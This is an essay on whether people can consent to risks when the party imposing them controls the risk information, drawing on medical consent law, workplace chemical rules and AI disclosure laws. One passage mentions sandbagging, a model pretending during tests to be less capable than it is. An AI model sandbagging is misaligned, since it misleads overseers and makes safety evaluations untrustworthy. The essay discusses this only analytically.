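# Informed consent when the risk-imposer controls the risk information

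## What informed consent requires and how a risk-imposer can control the facts

Informed consent is a competent person's voluntary authorisation of an act, given with an adequate understanding of its material risks. The idea developed in medicine, where for most of history doctors decided what to tell their patients. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* quotes an instruction to Greek physicians from the fifth century BCE, "Conceal most things from the patient". In the twentieth century, after the Nazi experiments on prisoners, the judges at Nuremberg made the subject's voluntary consent a condition of research on human beings. Courts and regulators later made rules about what a doctor or an investigator must explain before going ahead.

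Many dangers arise outside medicine, and whoever creates them often knows far more about them than the people who might get hurt. A chemical company tests its own product, and an AI developer runs evaluations (tests of what a model can do or tends to do) on its own model and decides which results to publish. In both cases the risk-imposer, the party whose activity exposes others to a possible harm, also controls the information about that harm. Whether the exposed people can meaningfully consent depends on what consent requires, which the medical literature has worked out in most detail.

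### What it takes to consent

Consent makes permissible an act that would otherwise wrong someone. A surgeon who cuts a patient open would be assaulting her if she had not given permission. The permission covers the act under a particular description, so a man who lets a physician examine his testicles for cancer has consented only to a cancer examination.

Writers on the subject usually list five elements of informed consent: disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and the consent itself. Faden and Beauchamp (1986), in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, found more agreement on that list than on perhaps anything else in the field, but they did not use it as a definition. They thought it reflected malpractice law's focus on what doctors must say. A physician undergoing a procedure she already knows well can give informed consent without any disclosure. Under their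 own definition, a person gives informed consent when she intentionally authorises a professional to go ahead, with substantial understanding and in substantial absence of control by others. Competence, which they define as the ability to perform a task, determines who should be asked for consent.

Authorisation is central to this account. A person who authorises something must knowingly take on a share of the responsibility and give the other party her authority to proceed. Patients often do much less. Faden and Beauchamp compare a man who submits to his doctor's orders with a child who submits to a spanking from the school principal and who yields without giving permission. Silence can amount to consent where a convention makes it so, as when a patient sees the needle and holds out her arm. Without such a convention, silence authorises nothing, so residents who have never protested against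 a factory have not thereby approved its emissions.

Hospitals and courts need something easier to check, so they work with what Faden and Beauchamp call effective consent, meaning consent that satisfies the rules in force. Effective consent and real authorisation can each occur without the other. Faden and Beauchamp imagine a nineteen-year-old who, after long thought and good advice, gives a kidney to her twin in a state where patients cannot consent to surgery until they are twenty-one. She has authorised the operation, but her consent has no legal effect. Under a North Carolina statute, a signed form counted as valid consent if a reasonable person would have understood it, whether or not the patient did. A risk-imposer who has a signature, or a click on "I agree", may have satisfied a rule like this without obtaining real authorisation.

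Disclosure still matters because most people learn of a danger from someone who knows more than they do. They do not need every fact. Participants in a drug trial, for example, need to know its main risks but not the history of the disease. The usual test is whether the information is material, meaning that a reasonable person exposed to the risk would want it before deciding. A later, seven-part list in the reference article *Informed Consent* includes the word "material" in its disclosure element. Philosophers disagree about how much people must understand. Some hold that people who do not understand what they are agreeing to have not authorised it, while others think a fair opportunity to understand is enough. The dispute matters less here because a risk-imposer who withholds the facts prevents both understanding and the opportunity to understand.

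Using a product is an awkward case for informed consent. Customers act voluntarily, but sellers have much weaker duties to inform than doctors do. In most sales, the law does not require the seller to disclose everything relevant or to check that the buyer has understood it. Some writers on risk have nonetheless tried to infer consent from what people buy and tolerate. Wong (2016), in *Consenting to Geoengineering*, an article about deliberately altering the climate to counter global warming, describes this as implied consent: people who already accept one technology are taken to have accepted another of similar danger. Wong notes that the method needs an objective scale for comparing dangers, assumes that the values people show in markets apply to the rest of life and stay the same over time, and leaves the decision with whoever knows the scale. Beyond these difficulties, a customer agrees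 to the product only as she understands it, and her neighbour, who may share the danger, has not bought it at all.

### The taxi at the bridge

*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) illustrates the conditions for informed consent with a taxi ride. You are in the back with your two closest family members when a canal bridge ahead begins to lift for a ship. The driver, annoyed at the delay, asks whether he should try to jump the gap. You quickly work out that the jump would save five minutes and carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. You decline, as nearly anyone would.

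Häggström is criticizing the release of powerful AI models, and he wrote about GPT-5 shortly before OpenAI released it. He points out that nobody has a reliable probability for the AI case, that AI could kill eight billion people while the driver could kill four, and that the driver at least asks. He argues that all three differences give the head of an AI company more reason for restraint than the driver has.

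The taxi case is unusual in that the passenger knows the odds. Suppose instead that only the driver knows how this car has behaved on earlier jumps. Häggström remarks that he would not object to a manoeuvre with a $10^{-30}$ chance of a fatal accident, a risk far smaller than that of crossing a street. A sensible passenger would obviously refuse a risk of one in a hundred and obviously accept one of $10^{-30}$. Between those, her answer depends on the size of the risk and on how many bridges lie ahead, since the risks add up, but she can no longer tell how risky this jump is. If the driver assures her that he does this all the time and she agrees, she has agreed to a safe jump, and the one he is about to make may not be safe.

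A passenger's ignorance undermines her refusal much less than her consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a "No" to an intervention in one's body often counts as a "No" even from someone who lacks the information to authorise a "Yes". An uninformed passenger can therefore protect herself by refusing, provided the driver asks and stops when she says no.

### Four ways of controlling the facts

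The driver can keep the record from his passengers in several ways, and only some of them involve hiding anything.

He may withhold what he knows about the risk. Suppose he tried the same jump last spring and wrecked the car, but he does not mention it and asks "Shall we?" as if the question were open. He has said nothing false. Similarly, a doctor may conceal a bleak prognosis to keep a patient hopeful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes this as deceit even though the doctor tells no lie.

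He may instead disclose selectively, reporting true results while withholding others that would change the picture. For example, he might describe the three clean landings from five earlier attempts and leave out the two crashes. The passenger would then believe the record is no crashes in three attempts, when it is two in five. This is arguably worse for her than silence, because a passenger who has been told nothing knows that and may ask.

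Even if the driver honestly reports all five attempts, his passengers cannot inspect the car and have never seen the logbook. They have to rely on his word because they cannot obtain or assess the evidence themselves, a condition philosophers call epistemic dependence. They also cannot tell from what he says whether he is honest. Giving them the logbook would help only those who could understand it. *Informed consent in the fields of medical and technological practice* (Asveld, 2006) describes a dispute over mobile-phone antennas in which opponents cited numerous scientific publications that found harm to health, and public advisory bodies called that evidence flawed. Asveld observes that, to an outsider, the publications that found harm looked very similar to those that found none.

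The last way to control the facts is never to run the test. A driver who has never had his brakes examined can truthfully say that he knows of no fault. Ignorance alone does not invalidate consent. Bioethicists generally accept that people can give informed consent to a trial of a new drug whose side effects nobody has yet had the chance to discover, and the investigator can tell participants that the science is too new for her to know them. The driver, however, is ignorant because he has not had his brakes examined, and an examination might force him to cancel the jump. Häggström gives an example from AI. OpenAI's updated Preparedness Framework, its policy for testing dangerous capabilities, listed sandbagging (a model pretending during tests to be less capable than it is) among the matters the company was studying but did not yet test for. Because OpenAI published that gap, readers can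 avoid mistaking the absence of a bad result for a good one. The gap still affects how far every other result can be trusted, because a model that can sandbag can make the rest of the tests look reassuring.

Some risks don't call for a full explanation. A nurse, for example, does not owe each patient a talk on the remote dangers of a sterile needle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the case for a demanding form of consent grows as the intervention becomes riskier, more consequential and more controversial, and also "the more conflicted and unsupervised the practitioner". The taxi driver is conflicted because he gains or loses depending on what others believe about the risk, and unsupervised because only he has the record. A demanding form of consent is most needed when the person asking for it can most easily control the answer.

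### Shared dangers and the veto

A taxi has few passengers, and one refusal is enough. Large technologies expose thousands or billions of people, and it is doubtful that the medical idea of informed consent can apply at that scale. Faden and Beauchamp confined their definition to medicine and research. They granted that one could broaden "informed consent" to mean any substantially autonomous authorisation, but said that no significant document on the subject had ever used the term that way.

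The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson described the difficulty in 2006, and Häggström accepts his version. If every affected person has a veto, as a patient does, a single refusal stops any project that affects many people, and the technological progress that has created so much wealth stops too. With anything less than a veto, some people will bear a risk they did not agree to. Hansson thought this should not be called informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". Wong adds that some of the people affected by a change to the climate do not exist yet, and that people cannot choose to live under a different atmosphere.

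This is a good objection to giving everyone a patient's veto. But it does not follow that a risk-imposer may go ahead without asking anybody, and Häggström denies that it does. He asks for collective authorisation, in which a group approves a shared risk through a fair procedure and no single member has a veto. In practice he has elections in mind. Even if the AI companies succeed and no catastrophe follows, he expects their plans to upend the labour market and most of social life, and he thinks doing that without clear democratic consent would be an injustice to everyone. This argument is only as strong as his forecast of upheaval, but the whole population's exposure to a possible disaster would support the same conclusion without that forecast.

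Ordinary practice fits this middle position fairly well. Governments change traffic rules in ways that alter accident rates on a large scale, and nobody thinks each road user must consent first. Presumably people tolerate this because the government answers to them and because the rules and the accident figures are public.

Wong, writing on geoengineering, reports a more developed version of this idea from David Morrow, Robert Kopp and Michael Oppenheimer, who hold that a decision is legitimate if legitimate political institutions representing all affected people make it and respect those people's moral rights. Wong does not endorse this or any other model. People who favour participatory democracy will want citizens to decide directly, while those content with representative government may accept less direct involvement, and in Wong's view no account of consent can avoid this disagreement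 about political ideals. Wong also separates the legitimacy of a project from the justification owed to each person it puts at risk. A town may vote fairly to build a factory and still owe a justification to the family living next to it. Pacaol and Tumulak (2026) would weaken the consent requirement. In *Earned Consent*, they argue that the consent of states and citizens to solar geoengineering is not absolute and that others can override it.

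Collective approval needs adequate information as much as a patient's does, and in one way it is more fragile. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy names the Condorcet jury theorem as a central defence of democracy against Plato's preference for rule by experts. Suppose 101 voters face a factual question, for instance whether a plant's accident risk exceeds some limit, and each has an independent 60% chance of judging it correctly. The probability that the majority is right is

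$$\sum_{k=51}^{101}\binom{101}{k}(0.6)^k(0.4)^{101-k}\approx 0.98.$$

The gain comes entirely from the voters' independence, because independent mistakes tend to cancel out. If all 101 instead read the same summary from the company that runs the plant and vote as it suggests, and the summary is right 60% of the time, then the majority is also right 60% of the time, no more often than one voter alone. Adding voters doesn't correct the errors of a source they all share, such as a risk-imposer that controls the facts.

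Votes also settle whether a danger is worth bearing, a question of values to which no jury theorem applies. Voters still need the facts before they can answer it. Asveld distinguishes estimating a risk from evaluating it and thinks laypeople have real authority over the evaluation. She argues that the two can be separated fairly cleanly in medicine, because researchers test treatments under controlled conditions and describe the risks in much the same way. Estimates of technological risk are disputed because they depend on assumptions about how people will use a technology and how it will fail. She concludes that technology needs a more extensive procedure than medicine, with less decisive authority for each individual. If the party that wants to proceed also supplies the only estimate, the public keeps its right to evaluate the risk but must rely on that party's estimate to do so.

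A risk-imposer also cannot avoid the need for information by appealing to a weaker kind of consent. Besides explicit consent, Wong examines implied and hypothetical consent. Implied consent requires someone to show that the new danger resembles one people already accept. Hypothetical consent asks what people would agree to under suitable background conditions, and any version that imagines them well informed requires someone to know what well-informed people would know. In both cases, the party holding the test results would be judging on the public's behalf that the public agrees.

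People still need information about the risk after the activity has begun. A research participant can leave a trial at any point. Similarly, *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025), a paper on how the public might report problems with AI systems already in use, argues that the consent of the governed includes the power to revoke it, so people need a way to raise problems together after a system's release. Exposed people can use that power only if they learn what the system has been doing since they approved it, and the company that operates the system holds much of that evidence.

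## The duty to disclose: moral grounds and legal rules

Anyone who asks other people to accept a danger should tell them what he knows about it. Philosophers disagree about why, and the disagreement matters most for a risk-imposer that has never run the relevant test or that profits from a reassuring result. Courts and legislatures have made disclosure rules, first for doctors, then for employers, and recently for AI developers.

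### Understanding, control and honesty

Faden and Beauchamp require a patient to substantially understand what she authorises, and they treat disclosure as a means to that understanding. A doctor who withholds a material risk therefore leaves her unable to authorise the operation. The main codes of research ethics rest on the same idea and require an investigator to disclose a list of facts, then make sure that the participant has adequately understood them.

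Research participants often do not understand what investigators tell them. In a 2001 survey of American cancer patients in clinical trials, Joffe and colleagues found that 29% wrongly believed the trial treatment had already been proved the best one for their cancer, and another 40% were unsure. Millum and Bromwich (2021), who cite this survey in *Informed Consent: What Must Be Disclosed and What Must Be Understood?*, point out that research carried on much as before, which is odd if so many participants had not validly consented. Investigators may be complacent, but Millum and Bromwich think consent never required participants to understand everything that investigators must tell them.

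They argue for this with a pair of cases. Suppose a drug has four risks, A, B, C and D, and the researcher knows only about A and B because nobody has yet discovered the others. She tells a volunteer about A and B, adds that there may be unknown risks, and he agrees to take the drug. Now suppose she also knows about C but doesn't tell him, and everything else is the same. His consent seems valid if she did not know about C and invalid if she hid it. He understands the same things in both cases, so his understanding can't explain the difference.

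A defender of the understanding view could reply that the volunteer must understand whatever the researcher ought to tell him, which includes C only if she knows about it. Millum and Bromwich answer that this gives up the original reason for caring about understanding. A volunteer who has never heard of C is equally unable to protect himself from it whether or not the researcher knows about it.

In their view, the researcher who hides C acts wrongly because she controls the volunteer's decision. She chooses which facts he can weigh, so his choice is no longer fully his own. They call this fraudulent disclosure, although she need not intend to defraud anyone. A researcher who hides a risk to avoid worrying people also controls their decision, and she can do the same by leaving a risk off a list. Up to a third of people get a headache from a lumbar puncture, and a patient who hears a list of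 side effects that omits headaches will naturally infer that they aren't common.

On this account, a person seeking consent must disclose a fact if she knows it, has reason to think it is relevant to the decision, and judges that the other person would reasonably expect to be told. She must also explain it in a way he can understand. If she explains the risks in English to someone she knows speaks only Spanish, she controls what he learns just as much as if she had said nothing.

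The volunteer needs to understand much less. He needs to know only that someone is asking for his consent, how to give or refuse it, and what he would be permitting. Millum and Bromwich admit that this can seem too little. They imagine Billy, who stares out of the window while a doctor explains a trial that will implant a device in his brain. Billy may give valid consent, but the doctor also has a duty to help him decide well, and that duty gets stricter the more he has to lose. Bromwich and Rid, in *Can informed consent to research be adapted to risk?*, add a reason to worry about willing volunteers. People are usually less willing to do riskier things, and many research participants misjudge risk, so those who sign up for a very dangerous study are more likely to have misunderstood it than those who sign up for a safe one. If a town readily accepts a serious hazard, that may be a sign that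 its residents have not understood it.

Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill's *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007) treats informed consent as communication between doctor and patient, rather than a transfer of information from one to the other. A patient who consents waives a particular norm, such as the one against cutting her. Her waiver counts only if the conversation that led to it met the ordinary standards of communication, which require the doctor to be intelligible, relevant, accurate and honest. A doctor who withholds a serious risk fails to be honest with the patient, however she would have responded to the information.

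The taxi driver who wrecked his car on an earlier jump and now asks "Shall we?" fails on all of these accounts. His passenger does not understand the jump she agrees to, he has chosen which facts she bases her decision on, and his question implies that he knows of nothing against it. But suppose she has already read about the crash in a newspaper. She then understands the danger, and he no longer controls her choice by staying silent, but he is still being dishonest with her. The honesty account therefore best covers public statements from companies that never ask anyone's permission. If a chemical firm announces that its product is harmless and omits its own contrary findings, it wrongs its audience even though it has not asked for their consent.

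Millum and Bromwich's test works less well for an interested party than for a disinterested researcher. It relies on the risk-imposer's judgement about which facts are relevant and which ones people expect to hear. A company that would lose sales if customers knew about a hazard has a motive to judge the hazard irrelevant. Relying on people's expectations causes more trouble. Trial volunteers expect to hear about side effects, but people who live near a plant that has never published its accident record may have stopped expecting anything, so the company's duty would shrink the longer it kept quiet. To avoid this, "reasonably expect" must refer to what people are entitled to hear, whatever experience has led them to expect.

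In *A Puzzle about Consent in Research and in Practice*, Chwang argues that valid consent requires a doctor to disclose only what might change the patient's decision. A doctor treating mild dehydration, for example, may use the nearer of two equally good fluids without mentioning the other. But Chwang thinks doctors should sometimes say more. A patient who needs a leg amputated to save his life should be told whether it will hurt, though he will agree either way. Similarly, many people exposed to industrial hazards cannot stop the factory whatever they learn, but they need the facts to decide whether to move house, see a doctor or vote for someone who will regulate it.

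Rees, in *Patient Autonomy and Withholding Information*, argues that a doctor can support a patient's autonomy by withholding information if she has explicitly and forcefully said that this is how she wants to manage her condition. Rees's own doctor never told her that her long-term medication carried a risk of a permanent side effect. She thinks he wronged her but that her consent to the drug was still valid. So a risk-imposer can breach the duty to disclose without invalidating every agreement it obtained. But Rees's argument for withholding information depends on the patient's own wishes, so it does not support a company that decides for the public that people would rather not know.

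### When the risk-imposer does not know

In the case of the drug with four risks, the researcher who had never heard of C did nothing wrong by not mentioning it. Millum and Bromwich specify that her ignorance was not negligent. They also consider a researcher who has not kept up with her field and so does not know about a danger recently reported in several prominent journals. In their view the volunteer's consent is still valid, because she knows no more about the danger than he does and so cannot use the information to control him. She has instead broken a separate professional duty to be competent.

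That separation is harder to defend when the ignorance is deliberate. The taxi driver who avoids having his brakes examined has no result to hide, but he has decided what his passengers will be able to learn. This is much the same control that Millum and Bromwich object to, except that he exercises it before there is a result.

Their own test partly covers his case. He knows that he has not had the brakes examined, he has reason to think a passenger would care, and she would reasonably expect him to mention it. Bromwich and Rid hold that investigators must disclose such "known unknowns", including the possibility of undiscovered side effects and uncertainty about whether a drug's benefits exceed its risks. The honesty account supports the same conclusion, because "I know of no fault" suggests to most listeners that the speaker has looked.

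It costs a risk-imposer less to admit that it has not investigated a risk than to investigate it. A passenger who is told this can at least refuse to travel, but a resident who cannot refuse the exposure gains little from hearing that a plant has never tested its emissions. A duty to investigate on her behalf must rest on something other than consent, most plausibly the ordinary duty to take care before exposing others to harm. How much testing that duty requires presumably depends on how bad the harm could be and how much a test would cost. No risk-imposer can test for everything, and early drug trials exist because some risks only appear when people take the drug.

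### What a reasonable person would want to know

Courts have dealt with undisclosed risks mostly in lawsuits by injured patients. In February 1959 a neurosurgeon, William Spence, performed a laminectomy, which removes the back part of a vertebra, on Jerry Canterbury, a nineteen-year-old with severe pain between his shoulder blades. Canterbury had not asked about the risks. When his mother telephoned to ask whether the operation was serious, Spence answered "not anymore than any other operation." The day after the operation, Canterbury fell from his hospital bed, and within hours he could not move his legs. He still needed crutches at the trial nine years later.

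Spence testified that about 1% of laminectomies lead to paralysis. He thought it bad practice to tell patients this, because it might deter them from surgery they needed and the psychological effects might spoil the result. The trial judge dismissed the case without letting the jury decide it. In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ordered a new trial, so it established the rule that Spence had to meet without finding that he had broken it.

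Most American courts at the time asked whether the doctor had followed his profession's custom. The D.C. Circuit doubted that doctors had a real custom about what to disclose, and feared that medical witnesses would present a general habit of silence, or their own opinions, as custom. More importantly, a professional standard would let doctors decide how much patients are entitled to know. The court held that a risk is material if a reasonable person, in what the doctor knows or should know to be the patient's position, would probably consider it significant when deciding whether to have the treatment. Doctors need not mention dangers that everyone knows about, such as infection, but even a very small chance of death or serious disability may be material. By 2010, according to Chwang, about half the American states had adopted a patient-centred standard.

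The judges allowed two exceptions. A doctor may treat an unconscious patient in an emergency without disclosing the risks, and he may stay silent if disclosure itself would seriously harm the patient. He may not stay silent merely because she might refuse treatment. The court put the burden of producing evidence for an exception on the doctor, partly because he is usually the only one who has it. This is one of the few places where consent law directly addresses a party's control of the facts.

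A patient who sues under *Canterbury* must still show that the undisclosed risk materialised and injured her, and that a prudent person in her position would probably have declined the treatment if told of it. The judges chose a prudent person because they distrusted what an injured patient would say with hindsight. A patient with unusual but sincere reasons for refusing may therefore lose her case. A patient who escapes injury has no claim. The injury requirement matters more for large-scale dangers, because a company that hides a small chance of a disaster owes no damages under this rule until the disaster happens, and by then it may be unable to pay them.

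Until the UK Supreme Court decided *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), British courts judged a doctor's disclosure by whether a responsible body of medical opinion accepted it. Nadine Montgomery was just over five feet tall and diabetic. Diabetic women tend to have larger babies and face a 9–10% risk of shoulder dystocia, in which the baby's head comes out but the shoulders stick. Her obstetrician, Dina McLellan, did not tell her about this risk. McLellan explained that the chance of a grave injury to the baby was very small, and that if she raised the subject, "most women will actually say, 'I'd rather have a caesarean section'", which she thought was not in their interests.

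McLellan also decided against a scan at 38 weeks because the earlier ones were making Montgomery anxious about the baby's size. She would have offered a caesarean if she had expected the baby to weigh more than 4 kilograms. She estimated 3.9, but for a date five days before the planned delivery, and she ignored a 10% margin of error. The boy weighed 4.25 kilograms. His shoulders were stuck for twelve minutes, which deprived him of oxygen, and he has cerebral palsy.

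The Scottish courts had rejected the claim after considering the risk of grave injury, which in cases of dystocia was about 1 in 500 for damage to the nerves of the arm and less than 1 in 1,000 for cerebral palsy or death. The UK Supreme Court considered the risk of dystocia itself, which was nearly 1 in 10. Dystocia is an emergency that can involve pushing the baby back into the womb or cutting through the mother's pelvic joint. Whoever chooses which event counts as the harm can therefore make the risk look large or negligible without misreporting any number. The court held that percentages alone cannot settle whether a risk is material.

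The UK Supreme Court's test is close to the American one, but it also requires a doctor to disclose a risk if she knows, or should know, that this particular patient would care about it. Montgomery had expressed worry about the baby's size more than once, but the lower courts counted it against her that she never asked about specific risks. The Supreme Court thought it unreasonable to make disclosure depend on the patient's questions. It also said that a doctor does not meet her duty by overwhelming a patient with technical detail or routinely collecting a signature.

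Montgomery had to show that she would have chosen a caesarean if she had known the risk. The best evidence for this was McLellan's own testimony, given to explain her silence, that any diabetic woman told of the risk would choose one. The reasoning applies well beyond obstetrics. A risk-imposer concedes that a fact is material when it withholds the fact because people would refuse if they knew it.

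Spence and McLellan both said they were protecting their patients, and neither court accepted that as a general excuse. A company that keeps quiet to protect its sales has a weaker excuse. Neither case binds a chemical firm or an AI developer, because both rest partly on the special trust between doctor and patient, which the *Canterbury* court said goes beyond "armslength transactions". But the argument from dependence still applies. The judges described a patient's reliance on her doctor for information as "well-nigh abject", and people living with a hazard that only its maker has studied are at least as dependent on that maker.

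### Disclosing the interest as well as the risk

A doctor may describe every medical risk correctly and still hide something that matters to the patient. In October 1976 David Golde, a physician at UCLA, told John Moore that removing his spleen was necessary to slow his hairy-cell leukaemia. Moore agreed. According to his complaint, Golde had already arranged to take parts of the spleen for research. Over the next seven years Moore travelled from Seattle to Los Angeles several times, because Golde told him that his health required further samples of blood, bone marrow and sperm, and that only Golde could take them. Golde meanwhile developed a cell line from Moore's cells, which the university patented. Golde received rights to 75,000 shares in a biotechnology company, which also agreed to pay him and the university at least $330,000 over three years.

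In *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990), the Supreme Court of California assumed Moore's allegations were true in order to decide whether he could sue. It held that a physician seeking consent must disclose any research or financial interest, unrelated to the patient's health, that may affect the physician's medical judgement. It refused to let Moore sue for the taking of his cells as property, so he had no property claim to support a share in the business that used them.

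Golde argued that research on cells already removed from a patient could not affect the patient's medical interests. The Supreme Court of California agreed, but only where the doctor first thought of the research after the operation. A doctor who already plans the research might recommend the operation partly because of it, perhaps without realizing it, and might order tests that do the patient little good. The court did not need to find that this had happened to Moore, because a reasonable patient would want to know that it could have. The doctor's research interest is therefore material by the same standard as a medical risk.

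The duty to disclose risks and the duty to disclose interests serve different purposes, and fulfilling one does not fulfill the other. A patient can use information about a risk to decide whether to accept it, and information about her doctor's interest to decide how far to rely on his account of that risk. A chemical company that discloses only that it profits from a product has not told people how the product affects the liver.

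How much disclosing an interest tells people depends on what they already assume. Millum and Bromwich point out that someone can validly agree to lend her car for an hour without knowing why the borrower wants it, because borrowers don't normally have to explain. Patients, by contrast, assume that a doctor recommends surgery for the sake of their health, so Golde's silence misled Moore. Everyone knows that a company wants to sell its product, but outsiders usually don't know the particulars, such as a bonus that depends on the launch date or a financing round that depends on a clean test result. The California judges conceded that learning of a doctor's interest might distract a patient from her medical needs, and experiments have since tested whether such disclosures help the people who hear them.

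### Chemicals in the workplace

American workers have a right to hazard information that does not depend on a doctor-patient relationship or on a lawsuit after an injury. *Hazard Communication* (1983), a rule from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), required manufacturers and importers to assess the hazards of their chemicals. Manufacturing employers then had to pass this information to their workers through labels, safety data sheets, training and access to written records. OSHA's *HCS Final Regulatory text 2012* (2012) also requires employers to keep the safety data sheets that arrive with chemicals readily accessible to laboratory staff during every shift.

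The rule requires a manufacturer to review the available scientific evidence about a chemical but not to run new tests. If nobody has studied the chemical's long-term effects, an honest data sheet can be nearly empty. The manufacturer also writes the sheet, so a worker who reads it still depends on the seller for information about the risk.

Trade secrets receive only limited protection. A manufacturer may withhold a chemical's exact identity, but it must still tell workers about the hazards, and in a medical emergency it must reveal the identity to the doctor or nurse treating the worker. OSHA changed the trade-secret provisions again when it revised the standard in 2024. In *Department of Labor announces final rule updating the Hazard Communication Standard* (2024), it presented the change as a way to stop secrecy from interfering with safety information.

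### AI developers

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies its strictest rules to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with very large amounts of computing power. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, roughly those that could kill or seriously injure more than fifty people or do a billion dollars of damage in a single incident. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries, which they write themselves, of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and say how far outside evaluators took part.

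Some information goes only to officials. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of their models, and developers report serious safety incidents to the same office. They may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. It does not require an outside audit.

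New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's approach. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments with the legislature, and it takes effect in January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state, whereas California generally allows fifteen days.

Under the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, developers disclose much more to officials than to the public. Developers sign the code voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories whose models pose systemic risks give the European AI Office their full safety framework and a report on each such model by the time they put it on the market. They publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards.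 The code also calls for independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find anyone qualified.

A bill that US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would go further. It would require developers of the most advanced AI systems to give the Department of Energy whatever it needs to evaluate those systems, potentially including the code and the trained model. The public would still depend on what the department chose to disclose.

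Judged by the moral accounts, these rules do most to enforce honesty. A developer in California that publishes a false reassurance breaks the law whether or not anybody relied on it, and the attorney general can act before a disaster happens. The rules do less to limit developers' control over risk information. SB 53 requires a developer to publish and follow its own framework but does not prescribe the evaluations, so the developer still largely chooses which tests to run. It also drafts the summary and makes the first decision about what to redact. Developers have a good argument for some of this secrecy, because the details of a dangerous capability can help someone use it. But a chemical manufacturer that hides its formula must still tell workers about the hazard, whereas an AI developer may redact part of the description of the hazard itself.

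## Whether trust in an interested expert can ground informed consent

Even a company that obeys every disclosure rule usually writes its own account of the danger it creates, and the people exposed have to decide whether to believe it. Believing experts is normal. Few drivers could check the engineering of a bridge before they cross it. But a sceptic can argue that people do not give informed consent when the expert they rely on gains from their belief:

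1. A person gives informed consent to a danger only if she has an adequate grasp of its material risks.
2. Exposed people cannot check the evidence about those risks, because the risk-imposer holds it or because they lack the training.
3. They therefore have only the risk-imposer's word.
4. An interested party's word supports a belief only if the listener has separate reason to think the speaker honest and competent.
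5. The risk-imposer controls the evidence about its honesty and competence as well.

If all five premises are true, the people exposed to the risk have no good reason to believe what the risk-imposer tells them, so they do not understand the risks well enough to consent.

It is unclear what it takes to grasp a risk. Suppose a taxi driver truthfully tells his passenger that he has a spotless record, and she believes him because he has a kind face. Her belief about the risk is true, but she would have believed a liar with the same face. On Millum and Bromwich's account her consent is valid, because he hid nothing from her. Faden and Beauchamp require substantial understanding, and it is debatable whether a lucky true belief amounts to that. If it does, the sceptic's conclusion is too strong, since some people who take an interested party's word do give informed consent. But they cannot tell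 that they were told the truth unless they have a reason to believe that party. A regulator who wants to know whether a town has consented to a plant likewise needs a reason to believe the company.

### Deferring to people who know more

Most of what anyone believes about science and medicine rests on evidence that other people hold. Hardwig (1985) argued in *Epistemic Dependence* that this is often the rational way to form beliefs. He considers a layman who has not studied a question, could not study it competently, cannot judge the expert's evidence and may not even understand it. The layman can still have a good reason to believe the expert if he has good reason to think the expert has done the necessary work. This is an odd sort of reason because it has no bearing on the question itself. A cardiologist's excellent reputation, for example, is not evidence about a patient's heart.

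Hardwig argues, against Kant's advice to think for oneself, that a person who did this about everything would end up with crude and untested beliefs. He says a patient should not read up a little on her symptoms and then diagnose herself. She can ask other doctors about her cardiologist, but then she relies on them too. Experts also rely on one another. Hardwig describes a particle-physics paper with 99 authors, for which about 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting data. Many of the authors would not know how the team had arrived at a given number in it. If nobody could rely on evidence they had not checked, the authors could not rely on their own paper, and hardly any patient could give informed consent to surgery.

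So a person can reasonably believe something about a risk without being able to check the evidence. But Hardwig allowed that a layman may rationally refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the outcome, lies, or covers for colleagues. He thought bias mattered less among experts themselves, because "they will be found out." Colleagues can only find out a biased expert if they can examine her work. When a chemical company keeps its toxicology results private, outside toxicologists are nearly as helpless as the layman. A nearby resident must then defer to the company, whereas if the evidence were published, he could defer to the community of people who had argued over it, even if he couldn't understand it himself.

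Hardwig returned to the subject in a 1991 paper, which Kappel (2014) examines closely in *Believing on Trust*. The paper holds that if A has good reason to believe that B has good reasons to believe something, then A has good reasons to believe it too. Kappel finds this hardly controversial. The matching principle, that A knows whatever A knows B to know, follows from the standard assumptions that nobody can know a falsehood and that people know what follows from the things they know. So if A knows that B knows the water is safe, A can infer that it is safe.

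The hard part for A, who relies on the expert B, is knowing that B knows. According to Hardwig, A must believe that B is saying what she really thinks, is in a position to have the evidence, and does not mistake bad evidence for good. A chemical company with its own laboratories may be better placed than anyone to have the evidence, so the main doubt is about its sincerity. Hardwig concluded that the scientific community has "no alternative to trust, including trust in the character of its members". If scientists who work together depend on each other's character, people who live beside a factory depend on its managers' character at least as much, and they usually know less about that character.

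Kappel thinks trust can produce knowledge without any prior argument that the source is reliable, but even on his account, a company's control of the facts is a problem. He treats trust as a disposition to believe a source, which must be discriminating and must respond to contrary evidence. A physicist may well have such a disposition toward colleagues she has worked with for years, but a resident who reads a company's press release may not. Honest and dishonest companies can issue the same press release, and the resident cannot respond to contrary evidence that the company has withheld.

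An interested speaker can still be credible. Patients sensibly listen to surgeons, who earn money by operating. If a manufacturer announces that its own product damages the liver, its interest in sales makes the announcement easier to believe. A statement's credibility depends on whether the speaker would have said the same thing if the facts had been different. A company that would call its product safe whether or not it was safe gives its customers no information by doing so.

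Deferring to an expert is compatible with making one's own decision. Autonomous people act on their own values, and a patient who is badly mistaken about what a drug does cannot tell which choice fits her values. She may become more autonomous by relying on a doctor who understands the drug.

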